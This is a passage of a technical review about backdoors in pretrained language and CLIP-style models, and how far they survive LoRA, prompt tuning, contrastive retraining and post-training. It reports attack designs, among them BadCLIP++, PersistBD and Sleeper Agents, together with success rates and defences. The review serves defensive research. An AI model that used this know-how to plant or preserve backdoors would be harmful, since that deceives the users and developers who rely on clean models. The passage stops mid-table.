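*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies a different problem, how models pick up hidden traits from poisoned training data, but it comes closer to separating the effects of an update's rank and size. Low-rank LoRA generally picked up the traits at least as strongly as high-rank LoRA, and full fine-tuning always picked them up least. Penalising large weights at rank 256 made the model pick up the trait as strongly as a low-rank one. Limiting size thus reproduced an effect of low rank without lowering the permitted rank. But full fine-tuning stayed well below LoRA even with a penalty, so size can't account for the whole difference.

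To test whether a rank-8 update can remove an inherited backdoor, a researcher could start with a model from which full fine-tuning has removed it. They would keep only the eight largest singular values of the weight change in each layer and test the model again. If clean accuracy held up and the backdoor didn't return, rank 8 would be enough, and LoRA's problem would be that training doesn't find the right update. If the backdoor returned, its removal must have depended on the many smaller changes.

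Another useful experiment would train copies of one backdoored model at several ranks and with full fine-tuning, rescale the updates to equal spectral norms, and compare the ASR where clean accuracy is similar. Repeating this with updates of equal overall size would show which of the two measures matters. Each rank would need its own learning-rate search. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains why dividing the update by the rank r makes the best rate roughly independent of rank, but *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) finds that, with some starting values and scales, the best rate is proportional to 1/r.

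## Do prompt tuning and prefix tuning pass a backdoor on?

Prompt tuning and prefix tuning usually pass a backdoor on. Both leave the released weights unchanged and, unlike LoRA, add no correction to them, so the weights that respond to the trigger keep working. In tests on review classifiers, prompt tuning preserved slightly more of the backdoor than LoRA on average. Methods that insert vectors at every layer sometimes preserved less.

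### What a learned prompt can change

Four closely related methods train vectors for a frozen model and differ mainly in where they insert them. The table shows how many numbers a finished prompt of five positions contains for a model the size of RoBERTa-large (24 layers, each 1,024 numbers wide).

| Method | Where the vectors go | Numbers in the finished prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | Input only | 5,120 |
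| P-tuning v1 | Input only, generated by a small helper network during training | 5,120 |
| P-tuning v2 | Every attention layer | 245,760 |
| Prefix tuning | Every attention layer, usually with a helper network during training | 245,760 |

The methods that act on every layer use a key vector and a value vector for each position in each layer. The key determines how much attention the position attracts, and the value is the information it passes on. Together, these vectors contain 2 × 24 × 5 × 1,024 numbers. A helper network adds trainable parameters, but the user can discard it after training.

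The prompt can influence the rest of the text only through attention. If λ is the share of attention that one attention head gives to the prompt, the head's output at a text position becomes

(1 − λ) × (output without the prompt) + λ × (weighted average of the prompt's values)

The prompt therefore reduces the attention on the text and adds its own contribution to the output. In the first layer, it can't change how the remaining attention is divided among the words. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the trigger and 20% on the other words. If the prompt takes half of the attention, 40% is left for the trigger and 10% for the other words, so the trigger still gets four times as much.

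The division can change in later layers because the words' activations have shifted by then. But the same frozen weights process those activations, and training on clean data does not directly push the prompt to suppress the trigger. Removing the prompt restores the released model, including its backdoor. Users often train a separate prompt for each task on one frozen model, so all the tasks share the same backdoor.

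### Prompt methods on poisoned text classifiers

Zhao and colleagues tested three of these methods on the same poisoned models they used to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after clean training, averaged over their three triggers, for an attacker with surrogate data.

| Model and dataset | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | P-tuning v1 | P-tuning v2 |
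|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 71% | 97% | 96% | 92% |
| BERT, CR | 53% | 96% | 82% | 66% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 27% | 93% | 90% | 59% |
| RoBERTa, CR | 50% | 96% | 91% | 80% |
| LLaMA, SST-2 | 32% | 98% | 96% | no result |
| LLaMA, CR | 94% | 100% | 99% | no result |

For LLaMA with the sentence trigger on SST-2, prompt tuning and P-tuning v1 both left an ASR of 100%, compared with 14% after full fine-tuning. The paper's text also reports about 100% for P-tuning v2, but its tables contain no LLaMA results for that method.

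Some of the gap may arise because a small prompt learns less of the new task. With BERT and the sentence trigger on CR, prompt tuning reached only 80% clean accuracy and left an ASR of 95%, while full fine-tuning reached 91% and left an ASR of 28%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on SST-2, P-tuning v1 gave LLaMA higher clean accuracy than full fine-tuning with both inserted triggers, and both backdoors kept an ASR of 100%.

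#### Why does P-tuning v2 preserve less?

P-tuning v2 left a lower ASR than P-tuning v1 in all 12 direct comparisons on the two review datasets. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower ASR to P-tuning v2's larger number of trainable parameters, which would make the model more prone to catastrophic forgetting. P-tuning v2 still left a higher ASR than full fine-tuning.

Their other results don't support this explanation very well. When they gave P-tuning v1 more positions or a larger helper network, the ASR stayed stable. LoRA is another awkward case. At rank 8, on the usual two matrices per layer, it trains about 786,000 parameters in RoBERTa-large, roughly three times as many as there are numbers in a five-position P-tuning v2 prompt. Yet on SST-2 it left an average ASR of 86%, against 59% for P-tuning v2. (A helper network for P-tuning v2 could narrow or reverse the difference in parameters.)

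The position of the vectors may matter more than their number. An input prompt can affect later layers only through the frozen layers before them. P-tuning v2 instead learns new keys and values at each layer, including the late ones, where the trigger has already affected the representation.

It would be easy to test directly whether parameter count explains a difference in ASR. In RoBERTa-large, a prompt of 240 input vectors has exactly as many parameters as a five-position prompt at every layer. If the two left different ASRs at similar clean accuracy, with the learning rate tuned for each, parameter count could not be the reason.

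### Backdoors that are not tied to one task

An attacker who doesn't know the user's task can link the trigger to a fixed internal representation instead of a label, as Shen and colleagues did in BERT. *Obliviate* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested this backdoor and two others on RoBERTa-base. One of these, NeuBA, also links triggers to fixed representations. The other, BadPre, teaches the model to predict wrong words when a trigger is present. Kim and colleagues froze the model and trained either adapters or a prefix on 6,000 clean examples per task.

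The next table shows their results without any defence. For each trigger, they found the class into which it moved the largest share of inputs from other classes. Each figure is the average of that share over six triggers, which is close to a flip rate.

| Backdoor and regime | Film reviews | News topics | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues' backdoor, adapters | 100% | 100% | 91% |
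| Shen and colleagues' backdoor, prefix | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| NeuBA, adapters | 84% | 84% | 85% |
| NeuBA, prefix | 96% | 88% | 80% |
| BadPre, adapters | 95% | 96% | 92% |
| BadPre, prefix | 95% | 96% | 74% |

The overall averages are almost equal, at 92% for adapters and 91% for prefix tuning. Once training is finished, the adapters are more than three times as large as the prefix (1.44% of the model's parameters, against 0.44%). But the 0.44% figure leaves out the helper network used during training, so this comparison doesn't show whether the number of trainable parameters affects survival.

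The damage extends beyond classification. A prefix-tuned model with a version of Shen and colleagues' backdoor had an F1 score of 91 when finding names in clean text, but the triggers lowered the score by 88 points.

Kim and colleagues also report a simpler ASR, which counts an attack as successful if any of the six triggers causes an error. By that measure, BadPre reached only 51% on film reviews and 77% on news topics after prefix tuning. These figures are close to the 50% and 75% expected if every trigger made the model assign the same label to all inputs, since the tasks have two and four classes and inputs that already had that label would not count as errors. The backdoor therefore worked almost perfectly, but the attacker had little choice of label.

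#### A prefix that outweighs the trigger

A backdoor can be removed even when the pretrained model is frozen. Kim and colleagues designed a defence that adds two terms to the training loss. One enlarges the weights of the added parameters, and the other penalises attention that concentrates on a few words. With prefix tuning on film reviews, the defence cut the any-of-six ASR of Shen and colleagues' backdoor from 100% to 4.6%, while clean accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.2%.

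So there is a prefix that defeats this backdoor and still does the user's task, but ordinary training didn't find it. Luong and Chen make a similar argument about LoRA. The low figure also partly makes up for the missing ASR of a clean model, since it suggests that inserting these rare words does little harm by itself.

### How the verbalizer chooses the label

In prompt-based learning, which differs from prompt tuning, the user rewrites a classification task as a sentence with a blank, such as "It was a ___ movie". The model fills the blank, and a verbalizer maps the model's words to labels, for example "good" to positive and "bad" to negative. The template can be ordinary text or learned vectors, and users often train all of the model's weights as well.

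Whether the attacker's target carries over to the new task depends largely on the verbalizer, which assigns a word to each label. If the model represents the blank as a vector h, each label y gets the score e_y · h, where e_y is the output vector of that label's word. Suppose the trigger always produces an h that scores 5 for "good", 4 for "great" and 1 or less for "bad" and "terrible". The attack then produces a positive label whether the user's words are good/bad or great/terrible. If the labels are "politics" and "sports", the trigger will still push the model towards one of them, but the attacker can't easily predict which.

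The label can even be the opposite of what the attacker wants. A trigger linked to "yes" helps a toxic post get past a filter if "yes" means the post is harmless, but marks the post for removal if "yes" means it is toxic.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, dealt with this uncertainty by planting six triggers, each linked to a different representation of the blank. The backdoor is in the pretrained model, so users inherit it. Acting as users, the researchers then fine-tuned all of RoBERTa-large's parameters on six tasks, using simple templates. They counted an attack as successful if any of the six triggers changed a correct answer, and the ASR averaged between 98% and 100%.

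Most tasks had only 16 training examples per class, so the training was short and probably changed the weights very little. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed high with 128 examples per class, but that is still a small dataset.

Xu and colleagues also inserted random phrases into clean models' inputs, again counting an answer as changed if any of three phrases changed it. These phrases changed between 4% and 33% of correct answers, far fewer than the planted triggers did. But phrases they found by searching the clean pretrained model changed about 50% on average. A high ASR in a prompt-based model can therefore partly reflect a weakness of the original model. Phrases found by similar searches against conventionally fine-tuned classifiers did little better than random ones.

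#### Linking the trigger to words

Attackers can also link the trigger directly to words that users are likely to choose for their labels. Mei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *NOTABLE*, planted such a backdoor in the layers of the pretrained model that process the embedded words, so the adapted model inherits it too. After clean training on six tasks, the backdoored BERT had an ASR between 91% and 100%. Clean models had rates between 9% and 19% on five tasks and 47% on the sixth, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The backdoor therefore accounts for only about half of the 100% ASR on that task.

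Mei and colleagues varied the attacker's word list while the user's verbalizer stayed the same:

| Words linked to the trigger | SST-2 | IMDb | Toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common label words | 99% | 99% | 70% |
| Words found by an automatic search | 100% | 68% | 96% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each list alone has a gap on one task, but together they cover all three. A user is therefore unlikely to escape this backdoor just by choosing a synonym. Replacing the verbalizer with an ordinary classifier didn't help either. In a version with eight triggers, every trigger had an ASR of at least 98.5% on the same three tasks.

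The template can matter more when the attacker has linked the trigger to a representation of the blank. Mei and colleagues retested Xu and colleagues' attack with automatically chosen templates instead of handwritten ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the attack's ASR fell from 80% to 15%, close to the 9% they measured for a clean BERT. The ASR of their own attack stayed above 90%.

They also tried P-tuning with RoBERTa-large, and their attack kept an ASR between 88% and nearly 100% on three tasks. However, they describe the user's step as retraining and don't say that the model was frozen, so this result is weaker evidence about pure prompt tuning than Zhao and colleagues' results.

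### When the backdoor is in the prompt

Some attacks with similar names plant the backdoor during prompt training. According to *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (2024), the attacker in Du and colleagues' *PPT* (2022) trains the prompt's vectors to connect a trigger word with a target label. This backdoor is in the prompt and is not inherited from the pretrained model, so a user who trains a new prompt on a clean copy of the model does not have the backdoor.

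PoisonPrompt also plants its backdoor during prompt tuning, so its attack success rate doesn't measure whether a backdoor already in the pretrained model survives. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports a rate above 90% on six datasets and three language models.

In *BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a user sends a small dataset to a malicious company, which starts from a clean language model, trains both the prompt and the model's weights, and returns a finished classifier. With P-tuning, the ASR was between 90% and 99% on five datasets. The backdoor enters during adaptation, so these figures don't measure whether a backdoor already in a pretrained model survives adaptation either.

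Whether the backdoor survives matters if the user trains the returned classifier further. When Mei and colleagues used clean data to retrain models carrying the BadPrompt backdoor, the attack success rate was 60% on SST-2, 49% on BoolQ and 66% on toxic posts. They suggest that the triggers, which the attacker chooses to suit a particular dataset, work less well when the new task uses different words.

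An attacker who plants the backdoor in the pretrained model doesn't need to know anything about the prompt. *LMSanitator* (2023), which proposes a defence for prompt tuning, assumes an attacker who has never seen the user's data, prompt or classifier but can send inputs to the finished system. The attacker tries the planted triggers, sees which label each one produces, and picks the most useful trigger.

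## What happens to backdoors in CLIP-style image-text models?

Whether a backdoor in a CLIP-style model takes effect depends on how the user turns the model's output into a label. In one test by Liang and colleagues, a poisoned CLIP model gave the attacker's label to 97% of triggered images when it classified them by matching them to captions. When they froze the same image encoder and trained a linear classifier on it, the rate was 0.2%.

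CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, whose outputs are lists of numbers in the same space. Contrastive training pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions in the batch. If v_i and t_i are the representations of image i and its caption, both scaled to length 1, the loss for that image is

−log [ exp(v_i · t_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(v_i · t_j / τ) ]

The sum runs over all captions in the batch, and the learned number τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. A second term compares each caption with all the images in the same way.

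An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding training pairs that match images containing a trigger with captions about a target, such as a banana. The images differ in almost everything but the trigger, so training ties the trigger to the captions' meaning. Carlini and Terzis (2021) point out in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that the attacker controls only where a triggered image lies in the embedding space shared by images and text. Whether the image gets the wrong label depends on how the user then uses the model.

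Poisoning 300 of 3 million pairs, or one in 10,000, produced an attack success rate (ASR) of about 50% when captions served as the classifier. It also made the model embed triggered images close together. The typical similarity between two triggered images was 0.78, compared with 0.1 for two ordinary images.

In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) reached 95% with only 75 poisoned pairs in a dataset of the same size. They trained for about 17 times as many steps, which may explain the difference.

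### Five ways to use the same model

| Use | What the user trains | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification | nothing | the closest caption, such as "a photo of a dog" |
| Linear probing | a linear classifier | the new classifier |
| Prompt tuning | vectors that replace the caption's wording | the closest caption with learned wording |
| Full fine-tuning on labels | the image encoder and a classifier | the new classifier |
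| Further contrastive training | both encoders, on image-caption pairs | usually the closest caption |

Backdoor survival has to be tested separately for each way of using the model. A high zero-shot attack success rate (ASR) shows only that the released model has a working backdoor, because the user has not trained anything yet.

### Why can a linear probe be safe when zero-shot use is not?

Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work in zero-shot use but not through a linear probe, and did not determine why. Later results make this difference harder to explain. The table shows ASRs on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with "banana" as the target class. BadCLIP (2024) and BadCLIP++ (2026) are attacks that Liang and colleagues designed to survive fine-tuning.

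| Backdoor | How the model learned it | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | pretraining from scratch on 3 million pairs | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Small patch | short extra training of OpenAI's CLIP | 97.0% | 0.2% |
| Faint noise over the image | short extra training of OpenAI's CLIP | 99.6% | 0.01% |
| BadCLIP | short extra training of OpenAI's CLIP | 98.8% | 76.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | short extra training of OpenAI's CLIP | 99.99% | 87.4% |

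The first row comes from Bansal and colleagues and the others from Liang and colleagues. Two similar patches gave opposite results with a linear probe, so the kind of trigger can't fully explain the difference.

One possible explanation is that the model can represent a triggered image similarly to the banana caption without representing it similarly to a photograph of a banana. Suppose representations have three coordinates, for banana features, dog features and the trigger. Suppose also that the poisoned model represents the banana caption as (1, 0, 1), the dog caption as (0, 1, 0) and a triggered photograph of a dog as (0, 1, 3). Without scaling the vectors to length 1, the photograph's dot product is 3 with the banana caption and 1 with the dog caption, so zero-shot classification labels it a banana.

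A linear probe learns from clean photographs instead of captions. If the third coordinate is 0 in all of these photographs, a classifier that starts with zero weights never learns to use it, and still classifies the triggered dog as a dog. But if real bananas are at (1, 0, 0.5), the classifier learns to treat the third coordinate as a sign of a banana, and classifies the triggered dog as a banana.

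The table could be explained by long pretraining on poisoned data giving real bananas and triggered images some shared features, while a short period of extra training does not. BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ optimise the trigger so that triggered images resemble the target class. However, the average distance Bansal and colleagues measured between real bananas and triggered images corresponds to a cosine similarity of only about 0.25, so any shared features must be a small part of the representation.

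Zero-shot labels may also be easier to change. Captions for similar objects have similar representations, so a small shift in an image's representation may make another caption the closest. A probe trained on many labelled images may separate the classes by a wider margin. Researchers could help distinguish the two explanations by measuring how far triggered images are from both the captions and the real photographs in both kinds of poisoned model.

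Evidence from linear probes on other datasets is mixed. For BadCLIP++, the attack success rate was 48% on CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%. Liang and colleagues report 73% on a dataset of cat and dog breeds, where they counted predictions related to the target as successes. About two-thirds of those breeds are dogs, so if any dog breed counted, a trigger with no effect would score nearly as high.

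### Fine-tuning the image encoder on labels

Full fine-tuning removed all four backdoors that Bansal and colleagues tested. They trained the image encoder for ten epochs on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs, 50 per class. The attack success rate fell to 0% for three backdoors and 0.17% for the fourth, and clean accuracy was about 41%. With 5,000 photographs, the attack success rate was still 0%, but clean accuracy was just 13%.

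The new classifier can't explain this by itself, since a linear probe on the frozen encoder left the patch backdoor at 89.8%. Most of the effect must have come from training the encoder. Jin and colleagues, whose hidden backdoor becomes active during full fine-tuning, found CLIP harder to backdoor than ResNet-50. They suggest this is because clean fine-tuning shifts CLIP's representations more.

### Further contrastive training and CleanCLIP

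A user without labels can continue training on clean image-caption pairs. Bansal and colleagues did this with 100,000 pairs and found that the original contrastive objective barely affected the backdoors. CleanCLIP, their defence, adds a second objective. It makes an altered copy of each image and trains the encoder to match the copy to its original and to tell it apart from other images. It does the same with captions. The total loss is

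L = λ₁ L_image-caption + λ₂ L_within

where L_within covers the image-to-image and text-to-text comparisons. The main experiments weight the two parts equally.

| Objective | Patch | Faint noise | Warped image | Patch with true captions | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 83.6% | 18–19% |
| Image-caption only | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.1% | 18% |
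| Within-image and within-text only | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% | 11–13% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 18–19% |

Bansal and colleagues explain that the backdoor depends on a false association between an image feature and a caption. Training on images without captions weakens this association, while the original training objective preserves the useful matches between images and captions.

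The amount of new learning probably matters too. The 100,000 pairs were a subset of the model's pretraining data, so the model had little left to learn from them with the original objective. The within-image and within-text objective was new, so it should produce larger gradients. This would also explain why using that objective alone lowered clean accuracy.

The comparison with labelled fine-tuning isn't quite fair, because labelled fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times as high. Contrastive training might also have removed more of the backdoors at that rate.

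CleanCLIP's results also depend on the amount and source of the data. With 10,000 pairs instead of 100,000, the patch backdoor still had an ASR of 53%. Bansal and colleagues also tried captioned images from other sources, with a higher learning rate and more weight on the second objective. The patch backdoor's ASR was then 29% after training on MSCOCO and 2.5% after training on SBU Captions. The order was reversed for the faint-noise backdoor, whose ASR was 0% with MSCOCO and 20% with SBU Captions.

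They also poisoned a stronger model, OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pairs, and then applied CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean pairs. The ASR fell from 94.6% to 17%, and clean accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%. The original CLIP had an ASR of 0% with the same trigger, so the remaining 17% comes from the backdoor.

### BadCLIP and BadCLIP++

BadCLIP aims to make the representation of a triggered image resemble both the image and text representations of the target class. If the target is "banana", clean training that keeps banana images close to banana captions should then do little to separate triggered images from those captions. BadCLIP++ also packs triggered images into a tight cluster near the centre of the target class, and looks for weights around which the loss changes slowly, so that small updates do less damage to the backdoor.

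Liang and colleagues planted each backdoor in OpenAI's CLIP by training it on 500,000 image-text pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. They then trained both encoders on 100,000 clean pairs for ten epochs. CleanerCLIP is a later defence that adds specially altered examples to CleanCLIP.

| Backdoor | On release | Plain contrastive training | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 97.0% | 64.5% | 17.1% | 38.8% |
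| Faint noise | 99.6% | 57.9% | 18.4% | 14.1% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 92.5% | 89.6% | 1.6% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 96.3% |

BadCLIP largely withstood CleanCLIP but not CleanerCLIP, so surviving one defence does not reliably predict surviving another. BadCLIP++ survived all three kinds of training. Clean accuracy after training was 53% to 55% for every backdoor, so differences in how much the models had learned are unlikely to explain why some backdoors survived better than others.

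The BadCLIP++ backdoor also survived CleanCLIP training on new sources of data. Liang and colleagues tested this with retrieval, in which the model finds the best match for a query. With BadCLIP++, the target ranked first for 96.6% of triggered queries after training on MSCOCO and for 99.98% after training on SBU Captions. The rates for BadCLIP were 58.9% and 98.5%, and those for the other attacks stayed below 2%.

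Part of this persistence depends on the attacker controlling the training as well as the data, which is possible for someone who releases a model but not for someone who can only add poisoned pairs to another party's dataset. Without the parts of BadCLIP++ that act on the model's weights, its ASR after CleanCLIP was 81%.

Liang and colleagues optimise the trigger on a clean CLIP model to make images resemble bananas, so it might work even on a model with no backdoor. They don't report the ASR of either optimised trigger on a clean model, so we don't know how much of the 99.98% comes from the planted backdoor.

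Another limit is that all the defences in the table used a learning rate of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, while Bansal and colleagues used a rate more than 100 times as high when they applied CleanCLIP to new datasets. The BadCLIP++ backdoor might not survive training at the higher rate.

#### What the bound on forgetting guarantees

Liang and colleagues' bound rules out forgetting in a clean step only if the learning rate is small and the clean and backdoor gradients partly agree. They prove that the gradients at least do not oppose each other when

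m > κ_G ε

Here m is the distance between the average representations of the target class and of the other classes, and ε is an upper limit on the distance between the average representations of the triggered images and of the target class. κ_G measures how much more easily changing the weights moves the representations in the easiest direction than in the hardest. If κ_G is 1, triggered images only need to be closer to the target class than the other classes are, but if it is 100, they need to be more than 100 times closer. Liang and colleagues do not report κ_G for their models.

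The proof also simplifies the training by replacing the gradient of the contrastive loss with a single direction, from the other classes towards the target class, although real batches pull images towards many different captions. It covers one step at a time, while the fine-tuning took about 15,600, and it assumes that each step keeps triggered images closely matched to their captions. Liang and colleagues rely on two penalties to maintain this match, but the attacker applies them before release and the user's training doesn't include them.

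The measurements give the theory limited support. The cosine of the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients averaged 0.035 for BadCLIP++ and was positive in 75% of batches, rising to 0.045 and 92% after CleanCLIP training. The gradients were therefore almost at right angles on average, and they opposed each other in a quarter of the original batches, so the theorem's conditions can't have held throughout.

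BadCLIP's average gradient cosine was −0.001, yet its attack success rate was still 92.5% after plain contrastive training. A backdoor evidently doesn't need aligned gradients to survive. It may be enough that clean training hardly affects it. Liang and colleagues don't report the cosine for the ordinary patch backdoor, so we can't tell whether alignment distinguishes backdoors that last from those that fade.

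The guarantee also holds only at very low learning rates. Liang and colleagues estimate the largest curvature of the backdoor loss at about 160,000 for BadCLIP++, half the figure for BadCLIP. If the two gradients have equal length, the guarantee holds up to a rate of 2 × 0.035 / 160,000, or about 4 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a tenth of the rate they used. The comparison is approximate, because they used a variant of Adam and the bound assumes plain gradient steps. The backdoor probably survived under conditions the bound doesn't cover.

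### Prompt-tuned CLIP

The main work on backdoors in prompt-tuned CLIP concerns backdoors that enter during the tuning. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) consider a customer who pays a company to adapt CLIP. The company keeps both encoders frozen and trains a small network that adjusts the wording of the class captions to each image. A malicious company can train this network to push every triggered image towards one class. One attack they test is also called BadCLIP, but it is a different attack by another group.

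For each class, CLIP-Inspector searches for a faint pattern that makes the model assign unrelated images to that class. If such a pattern is unusually easy to find for one class, that suggests a backdoor. The method judged 47 of 50 models correctly. Since 40 of the 50 had backdoors, calling every model backdoored would have been right for 40. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on this imbalance, was 0.973, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

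The recovered pattern can also help repair the model. Jindal and colleagues added it to clean images, kept the correct labels and retrained the prompt network. The average ASR fell from 84% to 6%, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

Jindal and colleagues also planted backdoors with three triggers in CLIP's image encoder, and their method detected all of them. But they didn't test whether these backdoors survive when an honest user tunes a prompt on clean data.

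### Uses that remain untested

The clearest gap in these studies is clean prompt tuning of a CLIP model with an inherited backdoor. The image encoder stays frozen, so the embeddings of triggered images don't change. But tuning could move the banana caption's embedding towards those of real banana photographs and away from those of triggered images. The ASR might then fall from the zero-shot level towards the linear-probe level.

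The studies don't test LoRA on a poisoned CLIP model either. Liang and colleagues also don't test BadCLIP++ against full fine-tuning on labels, which removed every backdoor that Bansal and colleagues tried. They note that their work covers only still images, not tasks such as matching video with text. Carlini and Terzis report that an attacker can poison the text encoder too, but don't test whether such a backdoor survives adaptation.

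## Do backdoors in language models survive instruction tuning and reinforcement learning?

Backdoors in language models often survive both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, sometimes at nearly full strength. In most tests, supervised training on clean examples accounts for nearly all of the backdoor removal, and preference training and reinforcement learning change little afterwards. The supervised stage can remove anywhere from almost none of a backdoor to almost all of it.

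### The three stages of post-training

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model in three more stages, known together as post-training.

The first is supervised fine-tuning, which includes instruction tuning.

The second is preference training. Each example has a prompt x, a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises log(1 + e^(−βd)), where

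d = log[π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] − log[π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)]

Here π(a|x) is the probability that the model gives answer a, π₀ is the model before this stage, and β controls how close the model stays to π₀. Training raises d by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

The third is reinforcement learning on task reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares the scores of several attempts at the same task. Leaving out some refinements, one step changes the weights by

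η Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(oᵢ|x)

where oᵢ is attempt i, and Aᵢ is positive if that attempt scored above the average for the task and negative if it scored below.

This sum includes only attempts the model made. If no task contains the trigger, a well-hidden backdoor almost never produces its target behaviour, so the reward program has almost nothing to penalise. For example, Zhan and colleagues gave their 7-billion-parameter agent about 19,200 attempts in this stage. Even if the agent had issued the malicious command in one of every 10,000 clean attempts, only about two attempts would have contained it. Training can still change the backdoor indirectly, through weights that clean and triggered inputs share.

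Putting the trigger in the training tasks wouldn't necessarily remove the backdoor, because an agent that leaks the user's data and then finishes the job still earns the full reward. A task reward would penalise a backdoor that disrupts the task, if that behaviour came up in training. When Boisvert and colleagues made the trigger send a web agent to the attacker's site, for example, the agent completed only 5% of its tasks.

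### Sleeper Agents and poisoned pretraining

An early and much-cited test is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). As *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, the researchers fine-tuned a Claude model to have two kinds of backdoor, and both outlasted standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in those with hidden step-by-step reasoning. Supervised safety training was the most effective countermeasure, especially for smaller models. Reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless behaviour did not remove a backdoor that inserts vulnerable code. According to Zhan and colleagues, one version inserted slightly more vulnerabilities afterwards, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be noise or a side effect of improved ability.

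Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, object that these backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, when an attacker may not have access. The objection is fair for an outsider who can only post text on the web, but it doesn't apply to someone who publishes a backdoored model.

Zhang and colleagues tested the outsider's attack. They pretrained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They counted an attack as persistent if it still had a measurable effect compared with unpoisoned models. Two of their three backdoors persisted. One made the model answer with gibberish, and after fine-tuning and DPO it still did so for up to 100% of triggered prompts. This backdoor persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.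 The other made the model repeat its prompt, which could reveal private instructions. The third, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist.

The clean data may explain the difference. Its safety examples included harmful requests with safe answers, which directly train the model not to comply, but nothing in the data dealt with gibberish after a trigger.

An experiment by Souly and colleagues fits this explanation. They planted a backdoor that switches the model's answers from English to German, then fine-tuned the model on German questions with English answers, which trains against the target behaviour itself. About 100 examples lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 lowered it to near zero in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. A developer who doesn't know the target behaviour can't choose such examples,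 unless safety training already covers that behaviour. Souly and colleagues say they did not assess realistic post-training.

### How much does the supervised stage erase?

The next table compares clean supervised training on three kinds of backdoored model. The tool-using agent comes from Boisvert and colleagues, the software-engineering agents from Zhan and colleagues, and the chat model from Souly and colleagues. The example counts include repeats.

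| Model | Clean examples processed | Learning rate | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using agent, 7 billion parameters | 2,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | above 90% |
| Software-engineering agent, 7 billion | 24,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 20% |
| Software-engineering agent, 30 billion | 24,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7% |
| Chat model, 8 billion | about 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | near 0% |

The backdoors differ in many ways, but the results follow the order that the amount of training would predict. Boisvert and colleagues used one-fiftieth of Zhan and colleagues' learning rate and at most about a tenth as many steps, so their result shows only that a backdoor survives gentle fine-tuning. The ASR was still 100% after training with rank-8 LoRA on up to 1,000 examples, but that run was also short.

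Boisvert and colleagues also fine-tuned a backdoored web agent on clean data at a higher learning rate, between 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, and its ASR stayed at 100%. They consider this a strong defence because the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data. But the attacker had made the poisoned examples by altering copies of clean ones, and had trained the model on both. The fine-tuning therefore repeated data the model had already seen, and new web tasks would have been a harder test of the backdoor.

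One of their results suggests that clean training may help a backdoor spread to new tasks. They planted the tool-use backdoor with retail tasks, and before any clean training the 3-billion-parameter agent misbehaved on only 55% of triggered airline tasks. After clean training that included airline examples, they report an attack success rate above 90%, apparently for both the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models. The two tests may have used different sets of airline tasks, so the effect needs a direct test.

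Continued pretraining on clean text also erodes a backdoor, but slowly. Souly and colleagues used five poisoned batches, out of about 143,000 in the whole run, to plant the language-switching backdoor near the end of Pythia's pretraining, then resumed clean training. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the steps lowered it by about the same amount. At first, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor too. Clean training soon eliminated most of these false activations, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident.

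Another test compared backdoors planted in the model with three different mixtures of clean and poisoned data. All three started with an attack success rate near 100% but faded at different speeds.

### Does reinforcement learning remove what is left?

Zhan and colleagues followed the supervised stage with 150 steps of reinforcement learning (GRPO) on software-engineering tasks. They tested ordinary backdoors and backdoors refined with PersistBD, their method for making a backdoor last. Strength is how firmly the released model links the trigger to the target, and compatibility is how far clean training steps reinforce that link.

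| Model and backdoor | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after supervised training | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
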